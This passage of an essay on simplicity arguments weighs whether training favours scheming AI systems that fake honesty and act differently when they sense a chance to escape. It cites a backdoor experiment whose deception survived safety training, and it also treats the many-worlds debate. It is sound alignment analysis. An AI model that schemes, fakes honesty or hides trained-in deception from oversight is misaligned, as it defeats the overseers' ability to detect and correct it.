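length(world model) + length(planning method) + length(goal),

and only the goal differs between an honest system and a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that the rest would be identical, because a schemer also has to work out why good behaviour pays and when to stop. But even if only the goal differs, the saving looks small.

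Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took one parameter would save at most 999,999 compared with a model whose goal is honesty, or about a millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. Both models therefore contain the concept, and they differ only in which concept they treat as a goal.

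A system could mark a concept as its goal by storing the concept's address. In Carlsmith's illustration, "pleasure" might be number 15 in a list of concepts, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, might be number 125,355. The first address takes 4 bits and the second 17. A 50-bit address is enough to pick out any of 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters by having a simpler goal, which is one part in twenty billion of a trillion-parameter model.

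How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on how training treats description length. Fifty bits is a negligible share of the network, but under the Solomonoff prior it would give odds of up to 2^50 to 1. Hubinger's analysis assumes something like this, with training selecting each system in proportion to its simplicity. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, and concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals but the difference may be very small.

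Carlsmith also points out that if training favoured simple goals strongly enough, it should produce systems with a goal like "maximize hydrogen", even if they were trained only to collect gold coins. People who worry about scheming usually expect goals more closely connected to training.

### Functions, programs and parameters

A related argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals lead to scheming and few lead to honesty. This argument depends on the number of goals rather than their simplicity. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize.

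They take a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and a function that gets the 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so nearly all functions that fit the training data fail on new sums. Real networks still learn to add, even though they can also represent the functions that fail. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and these often have parameters close to those of networks that work.

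Hubinger replied that the parody is based on counting the wrong thing, and that one should count programs instead. As in Leuenberger's election, many more programs compute a simple function, because a short program leaves room for useless code. In an example from the discussion, a network is a file of 8 million bits. A table of memorised answers takes up 4 million bits, which leaves 2^4,000,000 ways to fill the rest. A rule for addition takes up 1,000 bits, which leaves 2^7,999,000 ways. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to learn to add.

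Belrose objected that we can learn little about neural networks from programs for a universal machine, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose size and running time are fixed rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that Kolmogorov complexity describes networks badly in some respects and said that any consistent prior would do in its place. Belrose asked to see the argument worked out for parameters, where the claim that more settings produce schemers than honest systems could easily be false. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody had published a careful version.

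| What is counted | Who counts it | What the count favours |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that fit the training data | Belrose and Pope, as a parody | Memorising, which real networks mostly avoid |
| Programs, including useless code | Hubinger | Short rules, and perhaps schemers |
| Parameters needed to store a goal | Carlsmith | Schemers, but perhaps only slightly |

Belrose and Pope make a similar objection to the simplicity argument. In a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes, "simple" just means "likely", so nobody can use simplicity to show that schemers are likely. Carlsmith calls this kind of simplicity "trivial simplicity". If half the people in a town are men, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit to encode, but only because we have already assumed that every resident is equally likely to be guilty.

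The alternative is to find out what training favours. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also question whether an AI system has a goal stored in a particular place. They see a "goal" as a summary of how a system behaves, so there may be no separate goal whose length one could measure.

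People were still arguing about this in May 2026, when the post *counting arguments in ai safety* gave the general form of the argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. One later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity are the same argument, because "the goal is" is a shorter description than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits follow the shorter one will set the goal. Another commenter replied that counting means little once some possibilities are far more probable than others. For example, after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, most guesses about a coin's bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that it is close to 0.6.

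The second commenter cited an experiment. A system trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those games. Others answered that such a system is far too weak to scheme. A system that understood its training could collect the coin whatever its goal was, so moving the coin would not reveal that goal.

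Hubinger cites an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden harmful behaviour into language models. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics say this shows little about whether deception would arise by itself, because the researchers trained it in deliberately. Hubinger accepts that the models did not become deceptive naturally, but considers the result the strongest evidence so far on whether training would remove deception.

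### Many worlds or one

Quantum mechanics describes an atom with a wavefunction, which changes according to a fixed law. If the atom has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, the law produces a combination of both outcomes, but an observer sees only one. The textbook account adds a rule called collapse, under which only one outcome, chosen at random, remains after a measurement. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. Both outcomes then occur, each in its own branch of the world with its own copy of the observer.

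Eliezer Yudkowsky and other supporters of the many-worlds view argue that it is simpler because it leaves out the collapse rule. The extra branches don't count against it, because description length measures the laws and not how much they produce. For example, a program that prints every whole number is far shorter than one that prints a particular random million-digit number. If the collapse rule takes 100 bits to describe, a simplicity prior favors many-worlds by 2^100 to 1.

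Critics reply that Solomonoff induction counts only programs whose output begins with the observed data, which excludes a program that prints every branch. Similarly, a very short program could list every possible sequence of 60 daily sensor readings, including the real one, but it would not predict the reading for day 61. Marcus Hutter made this point more generally in 2010, arguing that theories that describe ever larger worlds eventually predict nothing unless they also specify where the observer is.

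A many-worlds program therefore has to specify the observer's branch. After 100 measurements, each with two equally likely outcomes, there are 2^100 branches, so specifying one takes 100 bits. A collapse program also needs 100 bits to encode the same results, because it gives them a probability of 2^(−100), so this alone does not favour collapse. Both programs also have to locate the observer in space, so those bits cancel too.

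The remaining disagreement is about the code that turns a wavefunction into readings. Supporters of many worlds say that many worlds and collapse both need this code, but collapse also needs an instruction to discard the other branches. Critics answer that a many-worlds program has to follow one branch from each reading to the next, which amounts to discarding the others. The program must also give the branches the right weights. If each of 100 measurements has a 90% probability of showing a 1, an encoding that uses these probabilities needs about 47 bits on average to record the results, while one that treats all branches equally needs 100. In quantum mechanics, the probabilities come from the Born rule, which some supporters hope to derive from the law itself and critics count as an addition.

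The two sides disagree about what the program has to print. If it must print the whole universe, the many-worlds program is much shorter, because a collapse program would also have to list every random outcome. If it only has to print one observer's readings, the programs differ by only a few instructions, and either could be shorter. A penalty for running time would change the result again. A program that stores 2^100 branches separately may do 2^100 times as much work as one that keeps a single branch, and Levin's Kt would add about 100 bits to its complexity.

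Waiting for more data would not help much, because the two views predict the same readings in any experiment physicists can currently do. Some versions of collapse do predict small deviations, which experimenters can look for.

### What a judge could settle in each

| Dispute | What has a length | Where agreement stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | A planner and a reward function | Whether behaviour nearly determines the real pair |
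| Scheming | A goal, a program or a set of parameters | Which kind of length training favours |
| Many worlds | A universe or one observer's readings | What the program has to print |

Having debaters show actual programs would help most in the dispute about many worlds. If the judge ruled that a program must print one observer's readings, each side could write that program for a small case, such as ten measurements on a single atom. The judge would have to name the language first, because the programs' lengths might differ by only a few dozen bits, and a language with a built-in instruction for discarding branches would favour collapse. The result would hold only for the programs shown, and the judge would still have to decide whether it carried over from one atom to the universe.

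In the dispute about preferences, the judge could ask Armstrong and Mindermann's side to write out the conversions in an agreed language. This would give an upper limit on c for that language, and therefore on how much simplicity could favour a person's real preferences over their opposite. But Kokotajlo's side could not show the real pair until both sides agreed on what makes a pair real. If they described different pairs, having the shorter program would not make a pair the one that captured what the person wants.

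Comparing programs would do less to settle the dispute about scheming, even if both sides could write them. The length of a schemer's goal in Python matters only if gradient descent favors goals that are short in Python. The judge can't choose the language here, because training already has its own biases, whatever they are. Researchers could measure those biases by training many networks on data that fit two rules and recording how often the networks learn each one. This is easy when the rules are color and shape, but to compare honesty with scheming, researchers would need a way to tell the two apart in systems that behave identically throughout testing.
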